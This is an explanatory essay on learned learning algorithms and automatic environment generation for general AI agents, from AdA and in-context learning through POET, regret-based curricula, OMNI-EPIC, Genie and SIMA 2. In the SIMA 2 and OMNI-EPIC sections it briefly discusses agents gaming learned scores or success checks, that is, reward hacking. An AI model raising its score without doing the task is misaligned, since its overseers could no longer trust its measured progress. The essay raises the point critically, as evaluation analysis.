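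XLand 2.0 has more than 10⁴⁰ possible tasks. The team drew a pool of 25 billion and used an automatic curriculum to pick tasks at the edge of the agent's ability, which worked much better than picking at random. The single-player agent had 353 million parameters and trained for 100 billion steps. If each step is one of the agent's 7.5 decisions per second, that comes to more than 400 years of play.

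To compare AdA with people, the team wrote 30 new tasks by hand and recruited 100 players, who first practised on 23 other tasks. Players had up to eight trials per task, or about five minutes. Over those trials, AdA's median score rose at least as steeply as theirs, especially in the first few. This is good evidence that AdA adapts quickly to new XLand tasks, but weaker evidence that it learns as people do, because it had centuries of practice in this kind of world and some players had a lagging connection. AdA also failed some tasks that people solved, including one that required using one object as a tool to move another, which almost never comes up in XLand.

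Several things had to grow together:

- **Model size.** Performance rose steadily as the Transformer part of the agent grew from 6 million to 265 million parameters, and the gain was larger when the agent had more trials. Counting compute instead of training steps, the largest model wasn't always the best choice.
- **Memory.** A longer memory helped even when the shorter one already covered the whole episode. Ordinary recurrent networks failed to adapt in these tasks, but adding attention recovered most of the Transformer's performance.
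- **Tasks.** A pool of 25 billion tasks gave better results than one of 200 million, and the difference was larger for the larger model.

Increasing size alone could also hurt performance. A model with 265 million Transformer parameters trained from scratch did worse than one with 23 million. It did better only after spending the first 4 billion steps partly imitating a small, already trained agent.

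The team described AdA as combining two of Clune's pillars, learned learning algorithms and automatically chosen environments. That seems fair, although people wrote the language used to express XLand's tasks. The count of 10⁴⁰ tasks is based on just four shapes, three colours and seven kinds of condition, so most of the tasks rearrange the same few elements.

Hoppmann and Scholz's 2026 survey ends its history of the field with AdA, now three years old, but also describes two later directions. AMAGO makes Transformer training more stable by reusing stored experience, and needs only a new input module for a new kind of environment. Hierarchical Transformers compare whole episodes, which lets smaller models learn from less data. In applied fields such as medicine, many researchers still use MAML because it is simple and needs little compute. Hoppmann and Scholz also report that different systems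 use different benchmarks, so it is hard to tell how much better the newer agents are.

### Language models do it too

OpenAI's GPT-3 made the same ability widely known in 2020. If its prompt contains a few examples of a new task, the model can often continue the pattern with no change to its weights. Its developers, Tom Brown and colleagues, described this in-context learning as meta-learning, with pretraining on text as the outer loop and adaptation within one piece of text as the inner loop.

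The comparison is more than a metaphor. Language-model training minimises

average over documents of Σⱼ (loss on word j, given the words before it)

and the insect network's training has the same form, with species in place of documents. A recipe, a contract and a table of football results each have their own patterns. A network that picks up a document's patterns from the first half will predict the second half better. So text gives a network a reason to learn in context, even though nobody designed it as a set of learning tasks.

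A small calculation shows how a Transformer could carry out such learning. Suppose the task is to find a weight w such that y = w·x, from the examples (1, 2) and (2, 4). Starting at w = 0, with a step size of 0.1 and half the summed squared error as the loss, one step of gradient descent gives w = 0.1 × (1×2 + 2×4) = 1. The prediction for x = 3 is then 3. Attention can get the same number without ever storing w. It multiplies the new input by each earlier input, uses the products to weight the earlier answers, and adds them up:

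0.1 × [2 × (1×3) + 4 × (2×3)] = 3

A second layer can take a second step, which raises the prediction to 4.5, closer to the correct answer of 6. In 2022 Johannes von Oswald and colleagues constructed weights that make a simplified Transformer do this, and found that small models trained on such problems behaved very similarly. Lingfeng Shen and colleagues objected that those models and their training differ a great deal from real language models. In a real language model, they found that the order of the examples affected in-context learning and gradient descent differently. The construction proves that Transformers can imitate gradient descent, but I would not conclude from the small models that large language models do so.

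### How much variety it takes

In *General-Purpose In-Context Learning by Meta-Learning Transformers* (2022), Kirsch, Harrison and colleagues measured what a network needs before it can learn new tasks instead of only recalling its training tasks. They made thousands of tasks from MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. Each task scrambled the pixels in its own way and shuffled the labels, so a scrambled four might carry the label 7. A Transformer saw labelled images from one task and had to label the next image.

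When trained on few tasks, the network memorised them all and was as accurate on the first image in a sequence as on the last. With more tasks, it used the early images to identify which training task it was facing, so it improved during the sequence, but only on tasks it had seen in training. When the network was large enough and trained on about 8,000 tasks or more, it also improved on new tasks, and it learned to sort pictures of clothing after training only on digits.

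The table shows accuracy on the 100th image, after 99 labelled examples. Guessing would give about 10%. VSML is an earlier system by Kirsch and Schmidhuber, and CIFAR-10 contains photographs of animals and vehicles.

| Learner | What people built in | Digits | Clothing | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient descent | the update rule | 70.3% | 50.8% | 14.8% |
| MAML | the update rule | 53.7% | 48.4% | 17.4% |
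| VSML | a pattern of shared weights | 79.0% | 68.5% | 24.1% |
| Transformer | no learning rule | 73.7% | 62.2% | 19.4% |
| LSTM | no learning rule | 25.4% | 28.1% | 12.1% |

The Transformer beat gradient descent at learning from 99 examples without being given an update rule. The LSTM did badly because it has little memory. Across the architectures Kirsch and colleagues compared, the amount of information each could carry forward predicted its performance much better than its parameter count did. None of the learners did well on CIFAR-10. The Transformer's accuracy there rose to about 45% when it received features from a network trained on ImageNet, so general learning ability did little to make up for missing knowledge about photographs.

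Training was also fragile. The loss often stayed almost flat for tens of thousands of steps before it suddenly dropped, and training on more tasks lengthened this plateau. Keeping the labels in a fixed order for part of each batch removed the plateau, apparently because the network could memorise something easy first. Kirsch and colleagues suspect that language contains many such easy patterns, which may partly explain why pretraining on text works so well.

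Later work on small models explains why variety in the training tasks matters. *Asymptotic theory of in-context learning by linear attention* (2024) derives the level of task diversity at which a simplified Transformer stops relying on the tasks it trained on. *Differential learning kinetics govern the transition from memorization to generalization* (Nguyen and Reddy, 2024) attributes the switch to a race between a part of the network that memorises and a part that generalises, rather than to a lack of room to memorise. Memorising takes longer when there are more tasks, so with enough of them the network learns the general solution first.

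The general solution may not last, however. Nguyen and Reddy's theory also accounts for why in-context learning sometimes appears and then fades as training continues. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) proposes a critical diversity above which the network keeps the general solution permanently. If large models behave the same way, spending extra compute on a fixed set of tasks could replace the learning algorithm with memorised answers. Cheap compute would then help this approach only if the supply of tasks grew with it.

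### Has pretraining already fulfilled the second pillar?

There is a good case that large language models have become learning algorithms. They can pick up a new task from a prompt, using a procedure that nobody wrote. Their pretraining also fits Clune's picture of a slow, wasteful outer loop that produces a fast learner. Hoppmann and Scholz observe that large models increasingly show abilities that earlier researchers needed special training schemes to produce.

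One objection is that a language model that translates a sentence after three examples may only have recognised a task it learned in pretraining. Kirsch and colleagues call this task identification. They could distinguish it from general learning because they knew every training task. It is much harder to find a task that is certainly new to a model trained on a large part of the internet. Hoppmann and Scholz think the field lacks definitions precise enough to settle whether such abilities are genuine meta-learning.

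This objection shows that in-context learning has limits, but it can still count as learning. The Transformer trained on digits had never seen clothing, yet it improved with every few examples. Every learning algorithm works better on some problems than on others, and the results from the bandit networks and AdA suggest that a learned one will fail on tasks whose structure was rare or absent in training.

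The objection about accumulation seems more serious. What a model learns in context disappears when the context does. Even within one context, AdA stopped improving after about 13 trials when it had trained on at most six. With training on up to 24 trials and a longer memory, it kept improving for over 30 minutes, but a human career lasts decades. Kirsch and colleagues note that ordinary learning algorithms often process millions of examples, and that a Transformer's computation grows with the square of the sequence length. A sequence 1,000 times as long needs a million times as many comparisons between its parts.

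Developers can give a language agent a file of notes that it reads at the start of each session. The notes preserve facts and instructions, but whatever the agent uses must still fit in its context, and its weights do not change. To change the weights, developers still use gradient descent with a hand-designed optimiser such as AdamW or Muon.

Pretraining has therefore achieved part of the second pillar by producing a learning algorithm that nobody designed and that works quickly on a wide range of tasks. Lasting learning still depends on hand-made update rules. A rule like DiscoRL's can produce lasting learning by changing weights over millions of steps, but it gives a new agent no knowledge to start from. Combining the two would come closer to what Clune described, but it would still need a source of varied tasks, which for language models has mostly been text written by people.

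## How can a program generate useful training environments?

Clune's third pillar requires an environment generator that supplies tasks in an order that suits the learner. Clune expects that finding general principles for making good environments will be easier for researchers than writing a whole curriculum by hand.

An agent learns from differences between its attempts, so useful tasks are ones it sometimes solves and sometimes fails. Suppose a task pays 1 for success and 0 for failure, and the agent makes 16 attempts between updates. If it succeeds one time in 1,000, there is a 98% chance that all 16 attempts fail, which leaves the update rule nothing to reinforce. An agent that fails one time in 1,000 learns just as little. If it succeeds half the time, almost every set of 16 contains both successes and failures. As the agent improves, useful tasks become too easy, so the generator has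 to produce harder ones.

Random generation supplies variety, but not much else. *Procedural generation of meta-reinforcement learning tasks* (Miconi, 2023) defines a space of small tasks, each with a few states, observations and rules for reward. Some of these values change each time, so the agent has to learn them afresh. The two-armed bandit is one task in this space. One random draw produced a crude game in which the agent must fetch a key before a door gives a reward. Another looked complicated but came down to a bandit problem in one of its three states. Mazes would hardly ever appear by chance, because neighbouring places have to connect in a regular way, so Miconi suggests building that structure in by hand. To do better, a generator needs some measure of which environments are worth keeping.

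### Why rewarding intelligence fails

One option is to measure the intelligence of the trained agents and reward the generator for increasing it. Clune considers this unrealistic because there is no agreed measure of intelligence, and even a perfect test would be a poor guide for a search that starts from very little. He borrows an example from Kenneth Stanley and Joel Lehman, who study open-ended search. If someone tried to breed bacteria for intelligence by giving them IQ tests, every bacterium would score zero. The reward would be too sparse to guide selection until something about as clever as a child evolved.

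A reward can also be deceptive, leading the search the wrong way. Suppose an agent in a maze earns reward for getting closer to the exit. The agent walks into a dead end separated from the exit by a wall and stays there, because the real route first leads away from the exit. Clune sees the same pattern in technology. Microwave ovens came out of radar research, and paying engineers to heat food slightly faster each year would not have produced one. He thinks a fixed target can still work when the learner is already close to it.

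### Novelty search and quality-diversity

Lehman and Stanley's novelty search ignores the goal and rewards agents for behaving differently from earlier ones. People first choose how to describe behaviour, such as by where an agent ends up in a maze. The search keeps an archive of earlier results and scores each new agent by its average distance from its nearest neighbours in that archive. An agent that stops in a dead end that earlier agents also reached, 1 metre from each of its three nearest neighbours, scores 1. An agent that ends in an unexplored corridor, 6, 7 and 8 metres from its nearest neighbours, scores 7, even if it is further from the exit. Novelty search can solve problems on which goal-driven search gets stuck.

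The search's results depend heavily on how behaviour is described. There are nearly endless ways to set a network's weights so that a robot falls over immediately, and a search that rewarded unusual weights would collect them. Rewarding novelty alone also does not encourage an agent to do anything well.

Quality-diversity algorithms add competition among agents of the same kind. One of them, MAP-Elites, divides the possible results into a grid. If the search is designing robot bodies, the axes might be height and weight, and each cell holds the fastest robot of that build found so far. The algorithm copies a robot, changes the copy at random, tests it, and puts it in the cell for its new build if it beats the robot already there. A small change to a tall robot can therefore produce the best short one. Clune calls this goal switching and considers it essential because it can improve a cell's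 design when changes to that design no longer help. Clune and colleagues used quality-diversity to let a damaged robot adapt within a minute or two. A related algorithm, Go-Explore, solved two Atari games known for their very rare rewards, with the help of a simulator that behaved identically every time.

These algorithms still search within one world that people supply. In 2017, Brant and Stanley varied the world too by evolving mazes alongside agents. A maze survived if at least one agent could solve it, and an agent survived if it could solve at least one maze. The mazes became steadily more complicated. But the algorithm didn't reward agents for getting better at a maze they had already solved, and it discarded any maze that no agent could solve yet, even if an agent could have learned to solve it with a little practice.

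### POET, step by step

Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2019), in *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)*, dealt with both problems by training a separate agent for each environment. In their test world, a two-legged robot seen from the side crosses an obstacle course. A small network with about 2,800 parameters controls its hips and knees. The robot earns points for moving forward and loses 100 for falling, which ends the attempt. It solves a course by reaching the end with at least 230 points. A few numbers describe each course, including stump height, gap width and ground roughness.

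POET starts with flat ground and an untrained agent, then repeats four operations:

1. Mutate. When an agent scores at least 200 on its course, POET may copy the course and change some of its numbers at random. It makes up to 512 candidates at a time.
2. Filter. POET tries an existing agent on each candidate and discards the course if the score is below 50 (too hard) or above 300 (too easy). It gives priority to courses unlike earlier ones.
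3. Train. Each agent practises on its own course. POET uses evolution strategies for this, the method that Lu and colleagues used to find their drift function, but other reinforcement learning algorithms would also work.
4. Transfer. From time to time, POET tries every agent on every other agent's course, both as it is and after one step of training there. If a visitor beats the course's own agent, a copy of the visitor takes over.

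When there are more than 20 active courses, the oldest retire.

One run shows why transfer matters. On flat ground, an agent learned to shuffle forward on its knees. POET then added small stumps to a copy of the course, and the kneeling agent kept tripping on them. After several hundred rounds of practice there, it learned to stand up and step over them. POET moved this agent back to the flat course, where it replaced the kneeling one and later scored 349. The kneeling agent reached only 309 with the same amount of training, and 3,000 more rounds on flat ground without transfer barely changed its gait.

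### Courses that direct training could not solve

Wang and colleagues took three courses that POET had created and solved, one with wide gaps, one with rugged ground and one with high stumps, and trained new agents directly on them with the same algorithm. The best scores from five attempts at each course were 17.9 on the gaps, 39.6 on the rugged ground and 13.6 on the stumps, far below the 230 needed to count as solved. The reward was deceptive because standing still avoids the penalty for falling, so the agents learned to walk up to the first serious obstacle and stop.

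The POET paper also tested a hand-made curriculum that started on flat ground and gradually raised the obstacles towards the target course. This often solved the easiest class of POET's courses but not the harder ones. Without transfer, POET solved none of the courses in the hardest class. In the full runs, around half of the transfer attempts replaced a course's existing agent, so agents regularly benefited from skills learned on other courses.

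This is strong evidence that a varied set of courses can teach skills that direct practice doesn't, but weaker evidence that POET is a better way to reach a goal chosen in advance. The researchers picked the test courses from those POET had already solved, and they acknowledge that POET isn't guaranteed to reach any particular target. The hand-made curriculum also received only as much training as POET had used on the line of courses and agents that led to each solution. This excludes the training POET used on other branches, although those branches also produced solutions to other courses. A full run took about ten days on 256 processor cores.

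### What Enhanced POET added

The original POET could vary only a few kinds of obstacle, and it measured novelty by comparing the numbers that described them. *Enhanced POET* (Wang, Lehman and colleagues, 2020) replaced both the obstacle set and the novelty measure. A small network generates the ground by computing the height at each horizontal position. The network begins with very few parts and random changes add more, so the landscapes start simple and become more intricate.

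Such landscapes have no list of stump heights to compare, so the new measure of novelty compares courses by how the agents rank on them. Suppose agents A, B and C finish in that order on flat ground, for values of 0.5, 0 and −0.5. On a longer flat course they finish in the same order, so the distance between the two courses is zero. On a course with stumps, C comes first because it lifts its legs high, B stays second and A comes last. The distance from the flat courses is then √(1² + 0² + 1²), or about 1.4. The measure ignores differences among very low scores and among very high ones, since those agents have failed outright or have nothing left to learn. It doesn't depend on any feature of walking, so it could also compare puzzles or games. In the original test world, the system needed about 82% more computation with this measure than with the hand-made one to produce equally varied and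 difficult courses. A stricter transfer test, used on its own, cut computation by about a fifth.

Wang and colleagues also proposed a way to measure progress when there is no final goal. They count the environments that were neither too easy nor too hard for all the agents so far and that the system later solved. The original POET ran out of new obstacles to make, so its count stopped rising after about 20,000 rounds. Enhanced POET's count was still rising at 60,000 rounds, though more slowly after 30,000 because harder courses took longer to solve. Each run took about 12 days on 750 cores.

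Direct training failed again on the middle and late courses, this time with PPO as well as evolution strategies. A curriculum that gradually changed the ground from flat to the final shape also did much worse than POET on these courses. Wang and colleagues still expect Enhanced POET to run out of new courses eventually, because a two-legged robot can physically cross only so many. After 20,000 rounds, more compute would have done little for the original POET, however cheap it was, because the system needed a richer world that people had to supply.

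### Choosing levels by regret

POET produces a collection of specialists. Often people want a single agent that can cope with levels it has never seen. In unsupervised environment design, a "teacher" program chooses levels to train one "student" for this. Teoh, Li and Varakantham (2025), in *Improving Environment Novelty Quantification for Effective Unsupervised Environment Design*, describe the main ways to reward the teacher. If it earns reward for low student scores, it learns to make levels that nobody can solve. Most recent methods therefore use regret:

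regret = score of the best possible agent on this level − score of the student

The best possible score is usually unknown. In PAIRED, the method that introduced this approach, a second agent trains alongside the student, and the teacher uses the second agent's score instead. Three imaginary levels show the effect:

| Level | Second agent's score | Student's score | Estimated regret |
|---|---|---|---|
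| Open room | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| Winding maze | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Goal walled off | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A teacher trained only to make the student fail would choose the walled-off goal. PAIRED's teacher chooses the maze, because the second agent's score shows that a much better result is possible there. If the student learns the maze, its regret falls, and the teacher has to find another level. In theory, when neither side can improve, the student's policy makes its largest regret on any level as small as possible, but nothing guarantees that training reaches this point. The regret estimate also depends on the second agent's skill, so a solvable level that is too hard for both agents gets a regret of zero, just like the walled-off goal.

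Prioritized Level Replay doesn't need a second agent. In the version that Teoh and colleagues describe, it generates levels at random, tries the student on them, and stores the most promising for practice. It estimates regret from how far results exceed the student's predictions, since a better result than predicted suggests that the student can do better than it usually does. Ignoring discounting, if the student predicts that it will earn 0.4 from some point in a level and then earns 0.9, that point contributes 0.5. If it earns only 0.1, the point contributes nothing. The level's score is the average over all points. ACCEL keeps the store of levels but replaces random generation with small edits to levels already in it. The levels start simple and grow more complicated, as POET's courses do, but they all train the same student.

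Teoh and colleagues call these two the leading methods for zero-shot transfer, or performance on new levels without further training. They found that both transferred better when the teacher also rewarded novelty. They measure novelty by fitting a statistical model to the situations the student has recently met and the actions it took in them. A level scores high if the student's behaviour on it would be unlikely under that model. Unlike Enhanced POET's ranking, this needs only one agent. The improvement suggests that regret alone leaves out something useful, though the evidence comes from the developers of the new measure.

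A more basic problem is that high regret doesn't always mean there is something to learn. Suppose two levels look identical, but the prize is behind the left door in one and the right door in the other. An agent built for either level alone would always score 1, but a student that faces both can average only 0.5, so its regret stays at 0.5 however long it trains. A teacher that selects levels by regret will keep choosing these two over a level with a regret of 0.3, even if practice could remove that 0.3. Beukman and colleagues showed that this can stop learning early, a problem Teoh and colleagues call regret stagnation. A more accurate estimate of regret would not help, since the regret in this example is already exact.

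### Encodings that could express any environment

POET, PAIRED and their successors choose from a human-defined space of environments. Enhanced POET's network can in principle generate any landscape, but it can't produce a door, a chess game or a sound. Clune calls an encoding "Darwin-complete" if it can express every possible learning environment, by analogy with a Turing-complete computer, which can run any program.

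His proposed encoding is a Generative Teaching Network, a neural network that produces training data or whole environments for another network. The first experiments had the fixed target of recognising handwritten digits from MNIST. The teaching network generated training images, and a student network trained on them and was then tested on real digits. A meta-gradient computed through the student's entire training was used to adjust the teaching network. Students trained this way learned four times faster than students trained on real digits, although the generated images looked nothing like digits to a person.

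A recurrent version could in theory produce simulated worlds with sound and touch, but finding such worlds is much harder than being able to represent them. Clune warns that the space may be too large to search, and suggests restricting it to worlds that obey our physics, which would also make the skills learned there more relevant to us. Architecture search and *AutoML-Zero* faced the same trade-off between how much a search space includes and how hard it is to search. People also chose the target in the digit experiment, so it didn't test the harder case, in which the teaching network has no such target and needs some other objective.

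### What should the generator aim for?

Clune favours a test with two conditions. Agents trained in earlier environments should learn the new one faster than untrained agents do, and they should make progress in it. Under the first condition, a world with arbitrary new rules does not qualify just because it is difficult. The second excludes tasks that agents have already mastered or have no hope of learning. He doesn't expect the test to work without changes.

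Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, define open-endedness from the point of view of an observer who watches a system produce one thing after another. Let ℓ(t, T) be the observer's expected error in predicting item T after seeing the first t items. The system is open-ended if its output is both

novel: for any t and any later T, there is a still later T′ with ℓ(t, T′) > ℓ(t, T)

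learnable: for any t < t′ < T, ℓ(t′, T) < ℓ(t, T)

Suppose that after seeing 10 obstacle courses, an observer predicts the 20th with an error of 3 and the 50th with an error of 5. The later course is harder to predict, as novelty requires. If the error for the 50th falls to 2 once the observer has seen 40 courses, the observer has learned something about it from the earlier ones. A television showing random static soon stops providing novelty, because the observer quickly learns everything there is to know about static. If someone keeps switching the television to unrelated kinds of noise, the novelty continues, but earlier channels don't help the observer predict the next one.

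By this definition AdA was open-ended for only about a month of training, after which its novelty began to level off. Hughes and colleagues attribute this to the limited range of XLand tasks and the size of the network. They also count AlphaGo, the DeepMind system that beat the best human Go players, as open-ended, because it kept finding strategies that beat people who had studied its earlier ones. But AlphaGo could only play Go, so a system can be open-ended without becoming more general. Clune makes a similar point by imagining a program that invents new music forever and never produces AGI.

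The definition also leaves the choice of observer open. A series of new aircraft designs could teach an engineering student a great deal but a mouse nothing. Hughes and colleagues treat people as the most important observers, and what counts as interesting is whatever the observer's error measures. This approach is reasonable for judging a system, but it doesn't give a generator a way to choose which of a million candidate tasks to try next.

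*Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress* (Herrmann and Schmidhuber, 2026) addresses how a generator can choose tasks before training, when learning progress is known only afterwards. Its compression measure adds the bits needed to state a model to the bits needed to state the data once the model is known. Memorising examples only moves bits from the data to the model, but finding a rule that explains many examples reduces the total. A task is interesting if more effort by the learner can be expected to reduce the total further.

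Herrmann and Schmidhuber prove that, under two broad assumptions about which data are likely, the chance of another drop is roughly

2^−(t − m)

where m is the complexity of the model at the last drop and t is the complexity searched so far, both in bits. Each further bit without a discovery therefore halves the chance of another one. The size and number of earlier drops hardly matter, although existing methods often favour tasks with the largest recent gain. Under a third assumption, which favours data that can be computed quickly, the theory predicts almost no further progress at all.

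The proof concerns running times far beyond those of any physical computer, so Herrmann and Schmidhuber also ran every program up to a certain length in three very simple computing systems, about 2.3 billion programs in the largest case. They again found that the longer progress had been absent, the less likely it became. They haven't tested the rule on agents in training, but it suggests a policy that is simple to compute, which is to use compute on tasks that have recently led to discoveries and drop those that have stopped producing them. They suspect the rule is too pessimistic for subjects like biology or the weather, where each discovery tends to reveal another layer of structure.

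### Does the generator need general intelligence?

One objection to the third pillar is that the generator may be as hard to build as the AGI it is meant to produce. To prepare an agent for science, law and engineering, a generator has to produce good problems in those subjects, put them in a sensible order, and recognise correct solutions. A program that could do that might already need general intelligence.

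A generator needs some way to recognise a useful task, but it doesn't have to be able to solve the task or know where it will lead. Evolution, Clune's existence proof, produced its environments without understanding anything. Organisms created many of those environments for each other. Gazelles gave cheetahs something to hunt, and cheetahs became a home for microbes. POET does something similar on a small scale. It changes a few numbers at random and checks a score, yet it made courses that taught robots to do things that direct training could not.

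A generator without understanding still needs a lot of compute, because it has to make and test many candidates for each one it keeps. Random changes to an obstacle course usually produce another obstacle course, but random changes to a program or a legal dispute mostly produce nonsense. Evolution also took place in a physical world that supplied consistent rules and tested every solution without any need for computation. In 2019, Clune suggested giving the generator access to the internet so that it could build tasks from real images, videos of people and animals, and textbook problems. This would greatly reduce the searching, but much of the knowledge in the curriculum would then come from people.

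## What do language models and world models add to environment generation?

POET and the regret methods use a score to choose environments from a space that people define. Models trained on human data can automate more of this process. A language model can judge whether a task seems worth learning and write the task as a program. As a result, far fewer of the generated tasks are nonsense. A world model can generate what an agent sees and hears without anyone writing rules for the world.

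### Which tasks are worth learning?

A generator can select tasks by learning progress, the recent change in how often the agent succeeds. This avoids regret stagnation, because progress falls to zero on tasks from which the agent can learn nothing more, even if regret stays high. But an agent can make progress on endless variations of one skill, such as laying out cutlery in slightly different positions.

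*OMNI* (Zhang, Lehman and colleagues, 2023) added a language model as a second filter. It first gives more practice time to tasks on which the agent is making more progress. It then tells the language model which tasks the agent already does well, asks which of the others people would find interesting, and multiplies the weight of every boring task by 0.001. Suppose an agent is making equal progress on 15 interesting tasks and 90 boring ones. The filter reduces the boring tasks' share of its practice from 86% to 0.6%.

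The main test had that mix of tasks, in a version of Crafter without the survival element. The boring tasks were repeats, such as collecting two, three or four pieces of wood. Zhang and colleagues also added 1,023 tasks that the agent always failed, so that any method that didn't avoid them would waste training time. They trained each agent with PPO for 100 million steps and counted a task as learned if the agent succeeded at least 20% of the time.

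| How the tasks were chosen | Interesting tasks learned (of 15) | Interesting and boring tasks learned (of 105) | Average success on interesting tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 3 | 4 | 10% |
| Learning progress | 9 | 55 | 52% |
| Learning progress and language model | 14 | 82 | 78% |

The filter even helped the agent learn the boring tasks, presumably because an agent that can make a pickaxe can easily do most of the repeats. In BabyAI, a grid world with 1,364 tasks, the agent learned eight tasks with the filter, four with learning progress alone and one with random choice.

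The language model did almost as well as an ideal filter that Zhang and colleagues built for comparison. But the researchers had made the boring tasks themselves, by repeating, combining or rewording the interesting ones. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a language model can spot redundant tasks, but much weaker evidence that it can recognise an unfamiliar task that will turn out to matter later, as radar research did for microwave ovens.

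### Writing the environment as code

OMNI's tasks all took place in worlds that people had built. Faldor, Cully and colleagues (2024), in *OMNI-EPIC*, had language models write the environments as well. The system works in a loop:

1. An archive stores every task so far, both learned and failed, as a description and a program. It starts with three descriptions written in advance.
2. The system picks a task from the archive at random and finds others like it. A language model reads these and proposes a new task in plain English, such as crossing a bridge with moving segments.
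3. A language model turns the description into Python code. The code sets up the bridge and the robot, moves the segments, gives reward for progress and ends the attempt if the robot falls. If the code doesn't run, the model sees the error message and tries again, up to five times.
4. A language model compares the new task with the most similar ones in the archive and discards it if it isn't interestingly different.
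5. A reinforcement learning agent trains on the task, starting from the agent that solved the most similar earlier task.
6. A separate piece of generated code checks whether the agent succeeded. If it failed, the language model can simplify the world or change the reward. After a fixed number of failures, the task goes into the archive as failed.

The success check is separate from the reward. For a task like running forward, the reward may encourage speed and rhythmic leg movements, while the check only tests whether the robot got far enough. The agent never trains on the check, so it has less opportunity to exploit mistakes in it.

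In one run with a simple wheeled robot, agents learned 16 tasks and failed 6, and the filter rejected one. After agents had learned to cross a bridge with gaps and a bridge with moving segments, the system proposed a bridge with both, and an agent learned to cross that too. When an agent failed to push a box onto a moving platform, the system left pushing out of later platform tasks. Each proposal takes more compute than one of POET's random changes, but far fewer are wasted.

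Faldor and colleagues also tested the system without its archive and without the requests for interesting tasks, and each time it produced less varied tasks. They measured progress with Enhanced POET's count of new environments that the system later solved, but included only those that a language model rated as interesting. The full system's count was higher and kept rising for as long as they could run it. This measure favours the full system, because a similar judgement had already filtered its tasks. The result on variety is better evidence, because it came from comparing the text and code of the tasks.

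Python can express any computation, so in principle this approach could satisfy Clune's requirement for an encoding that can express every possible environment. But the programs ran inside one physics simulator, and each agent learned one task. Faldor and colleagues did not test whether the collection of tasks could produce a generally capable agent.

### Worlds generated frame by frame

Code is a poor way to describe some environments. Nobody would want to write a program for a busy street that included every face, puddle and shop window. Google's *Project Genie* describes a world model as a system that predicts how an environment changes and how actions affect it. In a model such as Google DeepMind's Genie, the prediction is a picture:

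next frame = model(description of the world, earlier frames, latest action)

When an agent moves forward along a street, a world model draws the street from slightly further along, and that picture becomes part of the input for the next one. *Genie 3* (Parker-Holder and Fruchter, 2025) reports that its model draws 24 pictures a second and can create a new world from a sentence of text.

Because each frame depends on earlier ones, mistakes build up. If each second carried a 1% chance of a serious inconsistency, a world would have a 55% chance of lasting a minute without one and a 5% chance of lasting five minutes. Genie 3's worlds stay largely consistent for several minutes, and its visual memory goes back up to a minute. Its agents also have a limited set of actions, and it has difficulty simulating several interacting agents.

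These limits restrict what an agent can learn in a world model. AdA, DeepMind's agent for XLand, worked out hidden rules over several minutes of trials, which is possible only if the rules stay the same throughout. If a world model loses the information about which two objects made the black cube, an agent can't learn to experiment this way in it.

The Indian Express' *What is Genie 4, Google’s new world model* reports that Google DeepMind announced Genie 4 on 27 October 2026 and that the model can keep a scene consistent for up to two minutes, twice as long as Genie 3. The doubling probably refers to visual memory. Google DeepMind's *Genie 4* still lists drifting details, sessions of only a few minutes and interactions between agents among the model's limitations. The model is a preview for selected testers. Google DeepMind presents training agents in Genie 4's worlds as a future application,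 although it has begun experiments with robot simulation.

### SIMA 2 sets its own tasks

When it introduced Genie 2, Google DeepMind (2024) wrote that a shortage of rich and varied environments had held back the training of general agents for simulated worlds. A world model can generate the surroundings, but not goals or rewards. *SIMA 2* (Google DeepMind's SIMA Team, 2025) used Google's Gemini foundation models to provide the goals and rewards.

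SIMA 2 is a small Gemini model that sees the screen and controls a game with a keyboard and mouse. The team trained it first largely on recordings of people playing, then with reinforcement learning on tasks that came mostly from people. It needed this training. Without it, the same small Gemini model succeeded at only 3.2% of the game tasks, and a larger one at 7.0%.

After that, the agent can practise in a new game without further human demonstrations. One Gemini model sets a task based on the current situation, SIMA 2 attempts it, and another Gemini model uses the video to score the attempt from 0 to 100. A score of 50 counts as success. The agent then trains on its own scored attempts, and the cycle repeats.

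The team tried this in ASKA, a Viking survival game that SIMA 2 had not trained on. To measure improvement separately from task setting, they began with a fixed list of tasks, such as gathering berries and putting out a campfire. At first, SIMA 2 succeeded at less than a quarter of them. Its average score rose over successive rounds until it passed 50 on every task and exceeded the average of people who had played for several hours. When Gemini also set the tasks, SIMA 2 learned to use the game's unfamiliar crafting menu. When people then gave it step-by-step instructions, it got as far as building a shelter within an hour, much further than the original SIMA 2.

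A third test used worlds generated by Genie 3. The agent practised in city scenes, on tasks such as finding a lollipop in a sweet shop, and the team tested it in natural scenes, on tasks such as finding a red mushroom. Its scores rose on nearly all the practice tasks, often by 25 points or more, and on most of the tasks in natural scenes. The SIMA Team calls this the first preliminary example of an agent learning inside a universal world model, and presents it as a step towards the environment generator that Clune described in 2019. Clune belongs to the team and co-wrote *OMNI* and *OMNI-EPIC*, so much of the evidence for this approach comes from its leading advocate and his colleagues.

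The improvement on new scenery is encouraging, but the tasks mostly involved finding and reaching things. The team also split a set of worlds into training and test scenes in advance, instead of generating new ones in response to what the agent had learned.

A more serious problem is that the same model scored the agent during training and measured its improvement. The team had adjusted the scoring instructions to agree with human preferences on a small set of videos, but an agent that trains on a score can learn to raise the score without getting better at the task. The shelter is better evidence than the average scores, because anyone can see whether the agent built it. In NYU Tandon's *Google DeepMind is using Gemini to train agents inside Goat Simulator 3*, Julian Togelius, a games researcher at New York University, called SIMA 2 an interesting result and noted that earlier attempts to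 train one system on many games had not succeeded.

### Problems that a computer can check

Language models can also generate problems for themselves. In *Absolute Zero* (2025), one model both proposes programming problems and learns to solve them. Each problem is built from a program, an input and an output. For example, a program that doubles a number and adds one turns 5 into 11. The model may have to work out the output from the program and the input, find an input that gives 11, or write the program from several input-output pairs.

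To propose a problem of the first two kinds, the model sees some earlier examples, then writes a new program and an input. A computer runs the program to get the correct output, and rejects programs that don't run, that could do damage, or that can give different outputs for the same input. For the third kind, the model takes an existing program and proposes several inputs and a description. Valid problems go into a store, which supplies examples for later proposals. The model also writes the first problems in the store, so "zero data" in the paper's title means that no problems come from outside, although the model has already gone through ordinary pretraining.

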